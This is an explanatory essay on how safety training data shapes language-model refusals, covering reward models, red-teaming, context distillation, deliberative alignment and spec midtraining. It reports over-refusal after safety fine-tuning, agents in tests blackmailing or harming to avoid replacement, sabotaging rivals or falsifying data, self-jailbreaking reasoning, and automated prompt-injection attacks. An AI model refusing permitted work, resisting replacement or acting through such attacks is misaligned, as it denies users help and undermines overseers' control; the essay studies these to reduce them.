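Better demonstrations can also reduce the advantage of feedback. In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues gave the models harmful requests from StrongREJECT, both plainly worded and disguised in six ways. The Llama model gave unsafe answers to 34.3% of them after plain SFT, 6.7% after SFT with reasons and 1.2% after ORPO. In all three models, adding reasons closed at least three quarters of the gap between plain SFT and ORPO on this test without using any comparisons, but it closed at most about a seventh of the gap on WildJailbreak.

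## Why feedback also misses requests it was never collected on

Feedback in RLHF covers more responses to the prompts in the training set, but someone still has to supply those prompts, just as with demonstrations. A model can write a hundred answers to the request for a bank message, and a judge can score them all, but the developer still won't know how the model would answer a request for a parcel notice in Welsh.

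NVIDIA's recipe for *Nemotron 3 Nano* shows how a gap in the prompts can persist through every stage. The harmful prompts for SFT came from four public datasets, two about harmful topics and two about common ways of disguising a request. The reward model's safety comparisons started from the same datasets, with answers from five open-weight models. RLHF then reused the reward model's prompts, with 16 new answers to each. The number of answers per request grew at each stage, but any kind of request missing from the four datasets stayed missing from the safety data.

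Training can still change how the model answers other requests, because the same parameters produce all its answers. In one step of reinforcement learning, the algorithm samples answers $y$ to training prompts $x$ and gives each a value $A(x,y)$, which is positive if the answer scored better than expected. For a prompt $x'$ outside the training set, the step changes the probability of an answer $y'$ by approximately

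$$\Delta \log p(y' \mid x') \approx \eta \sum_{x,y} A(x,y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla \log p(y' \mid x')$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that most quickly makes $y$ likelier. The product of the two gradients is large and positive if the same change makes both answers likelier. A low score for a scam message in English therefore makes one in Welsh less likely only to the extent that the model produces them in similar ways. The formula for SFT is the same, except that $y$ is always the approved answer and $A$ is always 1. With either method, success on a request outside the training set is generalisation.

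That generalisation can be strong. In experiments by Janiak and colleagues, a model trained with PPO accepted only 2% of harmful requests from a collection it had not trained on. But the developer can't count on this for a new kind of request without testing it, and the test also needs prompts of that kind.

More answers per prompt are a poor substitute for more prompts even when the training prompts are representative. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats prompts and answers as separate budgets for this reason. In a simple case, a developer estimates a model's average reward from $n$ prompts with $m$ answers each. If the average reward varies between prompts with variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the rewards for a single prompt vary with variance $\sigma_y^2$, the variance of the estimate is

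$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_y^2}{nm}$$

Extra answers per prompt reduce only the second term. If both variances are 1, then 100 prompts with 16 answers each give a variance of about 0.011, while 1,600 prompts with one answer each give 0.00125. Many algorithms still need several answers per prompt. The formula assumes that the prompts come from the same source as users' requests. If the source leaves out a kind of request, drawing more prompts from it doesn't help.

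### How reward models score unfamiliar requests

A reward model can score an answer to any prompt, but the score may be unreliable when the prompt is unlike anything in its training data. Mu and colleagues examined a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, with no requests for unsafe content. On requests that the chat model should refuse, its scores did not separate perfect refusals, judgmental refusals and answers with forbidden content. Adding rule-based rewards put the three kinds of answer in the intended order.

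Meta found a less extreme version of this when it tested two public reward models on its safety comparisons for Llama 2. The models picked the same response as Meta's annotators 44% and 53% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Meta's own safety reward model reached 64.5%. Unfamiliar prompts may explain part of the difference, but the public models had also learned from people with different standards.

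The consequences are worst when the chat model and the reward model fail on the same request. If the chat model writes a scam message, reinforcement learning can correct the mistake when the reward model gives the message a low score, but a high score makes the chat model more likely to write it again.

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such shared failures in a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, and a separate reward model. Another language model wrote harmful prompts by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic from prepared lists, and wrote a harmful and a safe answer to each. The researchers first trained the reward model on the answer pairs it had ranked wrongly, then used it to train the chat model. For comparison, they also trained the chat model with the original reward model, on prompts of the same type.

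| | Helpfulness training only | Chat model repaired | Reward model and chat model repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Harmless but alarming requests refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |

The full repair used 4,000 prompts and the repair of the chat model alone used 3,000. The extra prompts probably don't explain the difference on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, because the full repair reached 91% there with only 2,000. A better judge therefore seems to have made the same kind of prompt more useful. The repair also depended on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Without them, the model refused 19% of harmless requests, up from 10%.

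In a second round of testing, the share of prompts that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. But the researchers built the prompts the same way in both rounds, so the drop mainly reflects progress on kinds of request they had already listed. Liang and colleagues note that their lists cover single text messages and may miss long conversations and images, and they leave tool use to future work.

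### The reward model that led to refusing everything

Having the right prompts is not enough if the comparisons leave out an important kind of answer. The comparisons had this gap in the experiment by Mu and colleagues where a chat model learned to refuse every allowed request in the test set.

Annotators had too few refusals of allowed requests to mark as bad. The training set contained 2,679 requests to comply with and 2,679 that called for a hard refusal. If each harmful request supplied one good refusal, and a third of the allowed requests supplied one bad refusal each, there were 2,679 good refusals and 893 bad ones, which matches the three-to-one imbalance the researchers found.

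The reward model learned from this data that refusals are usually good. On allowed requests, it gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers. The helpfulness comparisons, which made up the other 99% of its data, contained no requests for unsafe content and probably few refusals, so they did little to correct the error.

A small bias in the scores can have a large effect on a chat model that is unsure whether a request is harmful. Suppose the model estimates the chance of harm at $q$. Refusing a harmful request earns $a$ more than answering it, and refusing an allowed request earns $b$ less. On average, refusing earns more whenever

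$$q > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the model should refuse when the chance of harm is above 50%. If $b$ is a twentieth of $a$, that threshold drops to about 5%. When $b$ is close to zero, as it was here, the model should refuse at almost any chance of harm.

The resulting model had a perfect safety score. The researchers stopped it from refusing everything by adding bad refusals to the comparisons for allowed requests, which required no new requests. Sampling more answers from the chat model would not have helped alone, because the faulty reward model would have scored them. By contrast, rule-based rewards directly penalise the chat model whenever it refuses an allowed request in training, if the grading model recognises the refusal. An annotator doesn't need to have collected a similar example.

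### Why reward models go out of date

Meta kept collecting comparisons for Llama 2 because its reward models could quickly lose accuracy as the chat model's answers changed.

Suppose people prefer refusals that give a reason, so their ratings rise with length up to 40 words, then fall as the refusal turns into a lecture. Suppose also that the reward model can learn only a straight-line relation between length and quality. If the chat model's early refusals are 10 to 30 words long, the reward model learns that longer is better, which is correct in that range. Training then makes the refusals longer, and at 100 words the reward model still rewards every extra word. A few comparisons of long refusals would reveal the mistake, but more comparisons of short ones would only reinforce it.

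*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this argument in general form. If a reward model can't represent people's judgements exactly, training finds the best approximation for the answers in its training data, and a different approximation may be best for the answers the chat model gives later. RLHF may then fail to find the best chat model even with unlimited comparisons of the early answers and unlimited reinforcement learning. The theory in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* supports the same advice as Meta's experience, to collect comparisons of answers close to those the current model gives, but doesn't establish how many comparisons a developer needs.

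New comparisons of chat answers don't help if the chat model starts to work in a different setting. Kutasov and colleagues saw signs of this when they used Anthropic's *preference model* (the reward model in its RLHF) to select training examples for agents. They had Claude act as an agent in tens of thousands of invented scenarios where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the transcripts. In one version, a language model with written instructions first removed any transcript in which the agent misbehaved, and training then reduced average misbehaviour on three similar tests from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by the preference model's score worked even less well.

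Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was "not well calibrated" on what counts as appropriate behaviour in such scenarios. This fits their finding that nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat. However, the judge also had an easier task, because its instructions specified which behaviour to look for, while a preference model gives a general score. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the unfamiliar setting, but it does suggest that a developer entering a new setting should check an existing reward model before relying on it, and may do better at first with a judge that follows written instructions.

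### Finding prompts by red-teaming

The most direct way to find missing requests is *red-teaming*, in which people or models try to make a model break its policy. Meta's annotators did this for Llama 2, and the company used their prompts to collect comparisons and to sample new answers during RLHF. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) argues that human red-teamers find valuable examples but can't produce enough of them, or enough variety, for training.

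Developers therefore also train models to find prompts that elicit harmful responses. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes using one model to generate goals, such as obtaining advice on how to steal a car, and training a second by reinforcement learning to write prompts that achieve them. Moderation models and rule-based rewards help judge whether a prompt succeeded. The second model receives no reward for eliciting harm that they fail to recognise, so it isn't trained to look for prompts that do so.

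OpenAI has taken this furthest for *prompt injection*, in which a web page, email or file contains instructions meant to misdirect an AI agent. This is a different problem from refusing a user's harmful request, but the developer faces the same shortage of prompts. GPT-Red learned to write such instructions while several other models learned to resist them. In one test, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. The test attacks came from the same source as the training data, although OpenAI ran them in environments not used in training. As OpenAI scaled up the process further, it also found new threats that could break existing models.

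An automated red-teamer can also keep reusing a few successful ideas. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a red-teaming model trained alone produced tightly clustered prompts, even when its starting prompts varied widely. For example, it repeatedly wrote prompts about disinformation campaigns. Training it together with the defending model kept the prompts more varied, probably because the defending model learned to resist the old ones.

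Joint training does not always have this effect. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares answers to the same prompt, for joint training tended to reduce the variety of attacks. The researchers warn that this may limit how well the defending model handles unfamiliar attacks. A developer who wants broad coverage needs to measure variety directly, because a high success rate could come from thousands of versions of the same request.

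### Filtering real conversations

Red-teamers may miss requests that users make every day. A developer can find some of these by running a *moderation model*, a classifier for unsafe content, on real conversations. Mu and colleagues used one to gather about 6,700 conversations for safety training and label how the chat model should respond. Human labels matched 85% of its compliance labels, 90% of its hard-refusal labels and 96% of its soft-refusal labels.

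The developer finds only the harmful requests that the moderation model flags. Suppose users send 29,000 harmful requests in English and 1,000 in Welsh, and the model flags 90% of the English ones but only 10% of the Welsh ones. The developer will get 26,100 requests in English and 100 in Welsh. Welsh then makes up 0.4% of the flagged requests, down from 3.3% of all the harmful ones, and more training on the flagged requests would do little to make up for the missing Welsh ones.

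*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes an early remedy that OpenAI used to collect training data for its moderation model. Reviewers labelled a mixture of messages that the current model had flagged, messages with scores near 0.5, and messages chosen at random. Choosing messages with scores near 0.5 helps find harmful Welsh requests if the model is unsure about Welsh, but not if it confidently passes every Welsh request as safe. A random sample can reveal even those, but in the example above, reviewers would have to label 10,000 messages to find about ten.

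*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, warns that a classifier which missed something in live use will miss it again when the developer searches the logs. It suggests using a larger, slower classifier for the search. A separate classifier would also help with testing. Mu and colleagues used the same moderation model to gather training prompts and to pick unsafe prompts from WildChat for a test. Any kind of request the moderation model tended to miss would have been scarce in both sets, so a good test score could not show that the chat model handled that kind of request.

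### Choosing prompts on which the model fails

A large collection of prompts contains many that a model already handles well. NVIDIA removed tasks that Nemotron 3 Nano always solved after SFT from its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, to focus training on harder ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) applied a similar idea to refusal.

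They took 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each one 64 times. Three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful, and the share of harmful answers measured the request's difficulty. The model never failed on 2,607 of the requests and always failed on five. For each of the remaining 2,388, they picked a safe answer at random as the demonstration. They then fine-tuned the model on the half of these requests that it had failed on most often, and repeated the procedure with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

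Sampling 64 answers to a request can reveal failures that four samples would probably miss. If a model answers the request harmfully 1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in 64 samples is $1-0.99^{64}$, or about 47%, compared with 4% in four samples.

The training used SFT, but the model had written all the answers itself, and judgements of those answers determined which prompts and demonstrations were used. In the table, "mixed" means that the harmful requests alternated with an equal number of harmless requests that look like disguised harmful ones, each paired with an answer that did not refuse. The last column uses a random half of the eligible harmful requests instead of the hardest half.

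| | Before | Hardest half | Hardest half, mixed | Random half, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | | | | |
| Disguised harmful requests answered | 11.5% | 2.1% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused | 22.4% | 83.8% | 49.0% | 30.0% |
| Plain harmless requests refused | 4.5% | 32.0% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| **Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct** | | | | |
| Disguised harmful requests answered | 20.1% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
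| Harmless look-alikes refused | 14.3% | 90.0% | 66.2% | 52.4% |
| Plain harmless requests refused | 5.1% | 55.1% | 19.0% | 13.7% |

When training left out the harmless look-alikes, attack success on the larger model fell from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, whether training used the hardest half or a random half. But both models also refused more harmless look-alikes, with refusal rates on two sets of them rising from 14–22% to 74–94%. Training on the same number of ordinary prompts raised these rates by at most ten points, so the harmful requests caused most of the increase. Every disguised request in the training data had called for a safe answer, and the models seem to have learned to refuse disguised requests even when they were harmless.

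Mixing in harmless look-alikes reduced refusals of such requests to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller one, still well above where they began. It also raised attack success by two to six points. On disguised requests from a different collection, WildGuardMix, the larger model originally answered 3.2% harmfully, and the mixed versions answered 2.9% and 4.4%. The clear improvement on WildJailbreak did not carry over to WildGuardMix once the harmless requests were in the mixture.

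In the mixed versions, using the hardest requests reduced attack success more than using a random half, but it also led to more refusals of harmless look-alikes. Gupta and colleagues chose only among requests that WildJailbreak already contained, so their method finds the most useful prompts in a collection but can't identify what the collection lacks.

The method also drops requests to which the model never gives a safe answer, since there is nothing to use as a demonstration. This removed only five of 5,000 requests for the larger model and eight for the smaller one, but it could remove many more with a weaker model or harder requests. *Safety for Whom?* calls such requests the "drop set" and tries two ways to recover them. One is to keep sampling while steering the model more and more strongly towards refusing. The other is to pair the request with a general refusal the model gave to a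 different prompt.

### Varying the setting of a request

Developers can also widen prompt coverage by putting existing requests in new settings. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Anthropic's existing reinforcement learning environments for safety training. The environments covered many topics, but most contained a harmful request in the user's message, with a short system prompt or none.

The researchers kept the users' messages and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described circumstances meant to justify helping with the harmful request. The model never needed the tools, and there was always a person in the conversation, so the new environments were still quite unlike the tests, in which Claude acted as an agent on its own initiative.

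The researchers started from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 and compared training on the original environments with training on a mixture of original and altered ones. Misbehaviour on the agent tests fell faster with the mixture, an improvement they describe as "small but significant". They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the result doesn't show which of the two helped. But it suggests that training on old requests in new settings can help a model, without anyone having to write a demonstration or collect a new harmful request for each setting.

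Unused tools give a small gain, so training in which the model has to decide whether to use them could still help. *Behavior Beyond Text* found that in some cases models used tools to carry out as many as 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. Nawal and colleagues propose comparing training on refusals in text, on decisions about tool use, and on both together, with equal budgets. This would show how much of the tool-use problem a developer can solve with chat prompts alone.

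## Demonstrations that include reasons or the written policy

Most demonstrations in the experiments so far paired a request with an approved answer without giving a reason. When such training fails, the cause may be supervised learning itself or how little information each example contains. The four lock-picking demonstrations were consistent with 64 rules. Suppose we still use SFT on the same four prompts, but in each refusal the model now explains that it won't help because the user has announced a burglary or a theft. If the model concludes that a stated harmful purpose always calls for refusal, that settles three more of the eight combinations of features, and only $2^{8-5} = 8$ rules remain. If the model also explains in each refusal that nothing else about the request matters, only one rule remains.

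The case for including reasons in demonstrations assumes that the model will apply them to new requests, but it could learn only to recite them. Results from Nguyen and colleagues show that either can happen. Adding reasons closed most of the gap between SFT and training on comparisons for one set of harmful requests, but very little of it for another.

### Context distillation

Developers rarely have people write the reasons. They mostly use *context distillation*, in which a model answers a request $x$ with the written policy $c$ in its prompt. The developer then deletes the policy and uses the usual SFT loss to train a model to give the same answer to the request alone. If training works, the trained model answers as though the policy were still in its prompt, so the probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ that it gives to an answer $y$ is close to $p_0(y \mid c, x)$, the probability under the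 model that had the policy.

A developer could skip the training and leave the policy in the prompt, but the model would then have to process all of it with every request. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) add in *PolicyAlign* that models follow a policy in the prompt less reliably as the policy gets longer and more complex.

How much of the policy the trained model can learn depends on what the answers contain. If the model given the policy replies "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the demonstration is identical to one an annotator might have written from memory, and the policy has determined only which requests are refused. If the answer also cites the rule and explains how it applies, the trained model has a chance to learn the rule itself.

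### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early and influential use of this idea in the company's first reasoning models, the o-series. OpenAI argued that models previously had to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples", because developers used their policies to label data but never showed the policies to the model.

OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. For each safety prompt, OpenAI put the part of the policy for that type of request into the system prompt and recorded the model's reasoning and answer. A reward model with access to the policy filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. The reasoning referred to the rules, so imitating it taught the model what the rules were as well as how to apply them.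 In OpenAI's example, a user sends o1 an encoded request for help hiding payments from the police. The model decodes the request, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses.

In the next stage, OpenAI trained the model on safety prompts with reinforcement learning, using a reward model with access to the policy to score the results. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* points out that OpenAI selected examples for the quality of their reasoning only during SFT and avoided doing so during reinforcement learning. The post warns that a model rewarded for admirable reasoning might learn to produce it for show, like pupils who are graded on their accounts of how they did their history homework and describe diligent research when they actually used Wikipedia. OpenAI kept to this principle in its later safe-completion training, where,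 as Yuan and colleagues explain, both reward models score only the final answer.

OpenAI also ran ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. In the paper's introduction, reprinted in the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3*, OpenAI concludes that supervising the reasoning gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, which reinforcement learning then refines. If this is right, much of the training's effect comes from the demonstrations, as it did in the experiments by Mu and colleagues.

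The main results are less informative about the method, because o1 differed from the models it was compared with in much more than its safety training. It resisted disguised harmful requests better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless ones, but it could also reason at length before answering. Measuring what the reasons in the demonstrations contribute requires training the same model with and without them.

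### A thousand examples that cite a policy

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with the small dataset that Jia and colleagues later used to test SFT against reinforcement learning. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answer every request with the relevant policy in its prompt. GPT-4o scored each result for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000, balanced across categories and sources.

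They then fine-tuned each of six models twice on the 1,000 examples, once with the reasoning and once with only the final answers. Three were reasoning models, made by training smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's output, and three were ordinary chat models. The table gives the average share of safe answers on four sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before | Reasoning and answers | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
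| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| **Ordinary chat models** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

The reasoning helped all three reasoning models, and it helped the smallest one a great deal. It did not help the ordinary chat models, which became safer when they learned from the answers alone. Wang, Tu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning is unfamiliar to those models and disrupts what they had already learned about safety. Similarly, the reasoning models could have done worse on bare answers because answers without reasoning are unfamiliar to them. The comparison also covers only safety, so the ordinary models may have done better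 on bare answers partly by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

The quality of the reasoning seems to matter more than its presence. Training on SafeChain, a set of 40,000 demonstrations with reasoning that doesn't cite specific rules, brought the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to 70.6%, and training on a random 1,000 of them brought it to 67.1%. Training on 1,000 policy-citing examples that GPT-4o gave middling scores brought it to 83.9%, and the 1,000 with the highest scores brought it to 93.3%. The requests in the two datasets differ, so the policy may not account for all of the gap between 67.1% and 83.9%, but the middling and top-scoring examples came from the same collection.

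STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, and the models trained on it refused too many harmless ones, so citing the policy in every refusal had evidently not taught them when the policy permits an answer. Adding up to 915 harmless requests of similar form raised the share of harmless test requests that two models answered from 68.9% to 78.1%, while their safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### Behaviour that survives the new reasoning

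A model can learn to reason about a policy and still act as it did before. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small chat models on reasoning written by seven reasoning models, using the full collection of about 41,000 requests from which STAR-1 was drawn. Larger reasoning models gave safer answers, but training on their reasoning did not always make the chat models safer. Training on a much weaker model's reasoning did lasting damage to other abilities. A 14-billion-parameter model lost about half of its general performance after training on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

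The researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request. In many cases where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers often contained reasoning about safety too. The model had learned to reason about safety but did not always reach the right conclusion.

To trace the source of the unsafe answers, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each trained model with the same model before the training. They calculated the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for every word of an answer, then took the average. The average was lower for unsafe answers, so the trained model's predictions were closer to the original model's when it gave them. The difference between safe and unsafe answers was clearer in the models' internal activity at the last word of the answer.

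They used this to pick, from the eight answers, the one whose internal activity least resembled the original model's. That cut the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 28%, 31% and 35% on three test sets, whereas picking at random made almost no difference. For models that had also gone through reinforcement learning, the cuts were 22%, 35% and 48%, so feedback had not removed the old behaviour either. Resemblance to the original model doesn't prove that the old behaviour caused the unsafe answers. The method may also mostly find refusals, since refusing is what the training changed most, in which case it would also favour refusing harmless requests.

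Later training can also cause a model's reasoning to undermine its safety training. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after training on maths or code, reasoning models sometimes helped with harmful requests after justifying them in their reasoning, for instance by assuming that the user had an innocent purpose. Including a small amount of safety reasoning in the training data prevented this.

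### Showing an agent's reasons for behaving well

Anthropic's experiments with agents separate the right action from the reasons for it more clearly. The agents can reach their goals by blackmail, sabotage or a false accusation, but nobody asks them for anything harmful, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusals.

Kutasov and colleagues had already found that training on about 10,000 demonstrations of agents declining such an option reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, although the training scenarios closely resembled the tests. They then added a paragraph to the system prompt when generating new demonstrations, and deleted that paragraph before training. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, respect rules and norms, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to people. This is context distillation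 with a short statement of values instead of a full policy.

Both sets contained only transcripts in which the agent behaved well. With the extra paragraph, the agent more often discussed the ethics of its situation. In one transcript, it considered falsifying performance data, listed its obligations, and decided to object openly to how unfairly it was being assessed. Training on the demonstrations from the best paragraph reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. The paragraph may have helped by supplying particular values, such as deference to people, as well as by prompting the model to give reasons. The experiment doesn't distinguish these effects.

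"Reasons" here means the explanation in the visible answer. Kutasov and colleagues switched off the separate reasoning that Claude can do before it answers. A model can therefore benefit from reasons in its demonstrations without learning to write long private deliberations. The ordinary chat models in the STAR-1 experiment handled such deliberations badly.

#### Advice to users with a dilemma

A model trained on scenarios so close to the tests may learn to behave well only in that type of scenario, and the tests can no longer reveal the problem. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a very different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. The user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer in line with its *constitution*, Anthropic's document on the character and values it wants Claude to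 have. These were plain chats in which Claude took no actions itself.

Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the agent tests to about 1%. Training on scenarios that resembled the tests took about 85 million tokens to achieve the same result, 28 times as many. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour.

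Claude wrote the advice in several steps. It drafted a user's request based on a section of the constitution, revised the request, and answered it with instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer. Leaving out one step at a time showed which steps mattered.

| Advice dataset used for training | Misbehaviour on the agent tests |
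|---|---|
| All steps | About 1% |
| Requests not revised | 2% |
| Answers not rewritten | 19% |

Without the rewriting, training on the advice was hardly better than no training, even though Claude had been told to follow the constitution when it wrote the first answers. The quality of the answers can therefore determine whether a supervised dataset works, even when the prompts and the loss stay the same. An experiment in which demonstrations fail may have tested only mediocre ones.

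A comparison of two of Anthropic's released models supports the same conclusion. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those scenarios. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models also differ in other ways.

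Kutasov and colleagues list several limits. They worked mainly with mid-sized and small Claude models and have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Their tests cover a few kinds of misbehaviour, so a model that never misbehaves on them could still act harmfully in other situations. They can't fully explain why some of the methods work, and developers who start from other pretrained models may get different results. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

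### Teaching the policy through documents

Developers can also teach a policy before they demonstrate it. Anthropic generated documents about Claude's constitution in the style of ordinary pretraining text and trained a model on them, an approach called synthetic document fine-tuning. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large set of these documents and more stories about well-behaved AIs.

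Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the format mattered by turning each document into a user's question and Claude's answer. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour than on knowledge. The researchers suspect that a model is used to learning facts from documents, and that chats which present unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

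*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a separate stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The developer writes a specification of the intended behaviour, has a model generate varied documents that discuss the specification's rules and the reasons for them, and trains the pretrained model on those documents. Fine-tuning on demonstrations follows as usual. Many rules fit the demonstrations, and the documents are meant to influence which of them the model adopts.

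#### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues tested this with deliberately ambiguous demonstrations. In these chats, the assistant expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Such preferences could come from valuing affordable things, valuing American things, or simply liking those cheeses.

The researchers wrote two specifications, one that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and one that explained them by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about each, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed the values less strongly, so the demonstrations contributed too.

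This is the clearest evidence that supervised learning itself does not cause the limits of the demonstrations in the lock-picking example. Both stages trained the model only to predict text, without comparisons or rewards. The cheese chats alone could not determine which lesson the model should learn, and the documents supplied the missing information.

#### Results on agents

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues wrote a specification about how a model should regard its own replacement. It explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single chat exchanges, but in the tests the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm. They compared their method with a baseline modelled on the first stage of deliberative alignment,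 which used SFT on demonstrations that included reasoning.

| Harmful actions in the agent tests | Starting rate | Demonstrations with reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents made a very large difference for Qwen2.5-32B. For Qwen3-32B, demonstrations with reasoning produced most of the improvement without the documents. In both models, documents followed by demonstrations *without* reasoning also worked better than demonstrations with reasoning alone. This may matter to developers who monitor a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions and would rather not train that reasoning directly.

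Li and colleagues then kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, a model needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach a given rate, not counting the documents themselves. But with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero with or without the documents. The test was then too easy to reveal any remaining difference, so it is unclear whether documents would still help a developer with plenty of good demonstrations.

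The specification also covered the motives the tests were designed to provoke, so although the tests were unlike the demonstrations, they were not a surprise to the people who wrote the specification. A refusal policy, however, has to work for requests its writers did not think of.

#### Rules, reasons and cases

Li and colleagues used the same method to compare ways of writing a specification. One version stated five rules without explanation. A second added the values behind each rule, and a third, as long as the second, split the rules into many narrower ones. Both longer versions led to fewer harmful actions than the five rules alone.

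They differed more in how often the models misused the rules. A model trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action, and explaining the purpose of the rules apparently made this less likely. In Qwen2.5-32B this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. In Qwen3-32B the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compares fixed rules with concrete cases and directly tests their effect on refusals. It reports that training models to reason with varied cases made them safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests, and concludes that cases generalise better than a fixed list of rules. Its method uses reinforcement learning on reasoning the model writes itself, so the results are not evidence about SFT. Still, cases, detailed rules and explanations all give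 the model more information about which requests to refuse than a bare rule does, and nothing in these results suggests that a developer must choose only one.

### Correcting the model's own answers with the policy

In ordinary context distillation, the model imitates complete answers from a model that has read the policy. If the trained model starts its answer to a new request differently, those examples may not have shown it how to continue. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this problem in robotics by having an expert supply the right action for each situation the learner reached. *PolicyAlign* applies much the same idea to text, with a second copy of the model as the expert.

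Wu and colleagues first had a strong language model read the policy and invent requests that would violate it. The model in training, called the student, answers each request without seeing the policy. The teacher starts as a copy of the same model but has the policy in its prompt. At every word of the student's answer, the two models' predictions for the next word are compared, and training reduces

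$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

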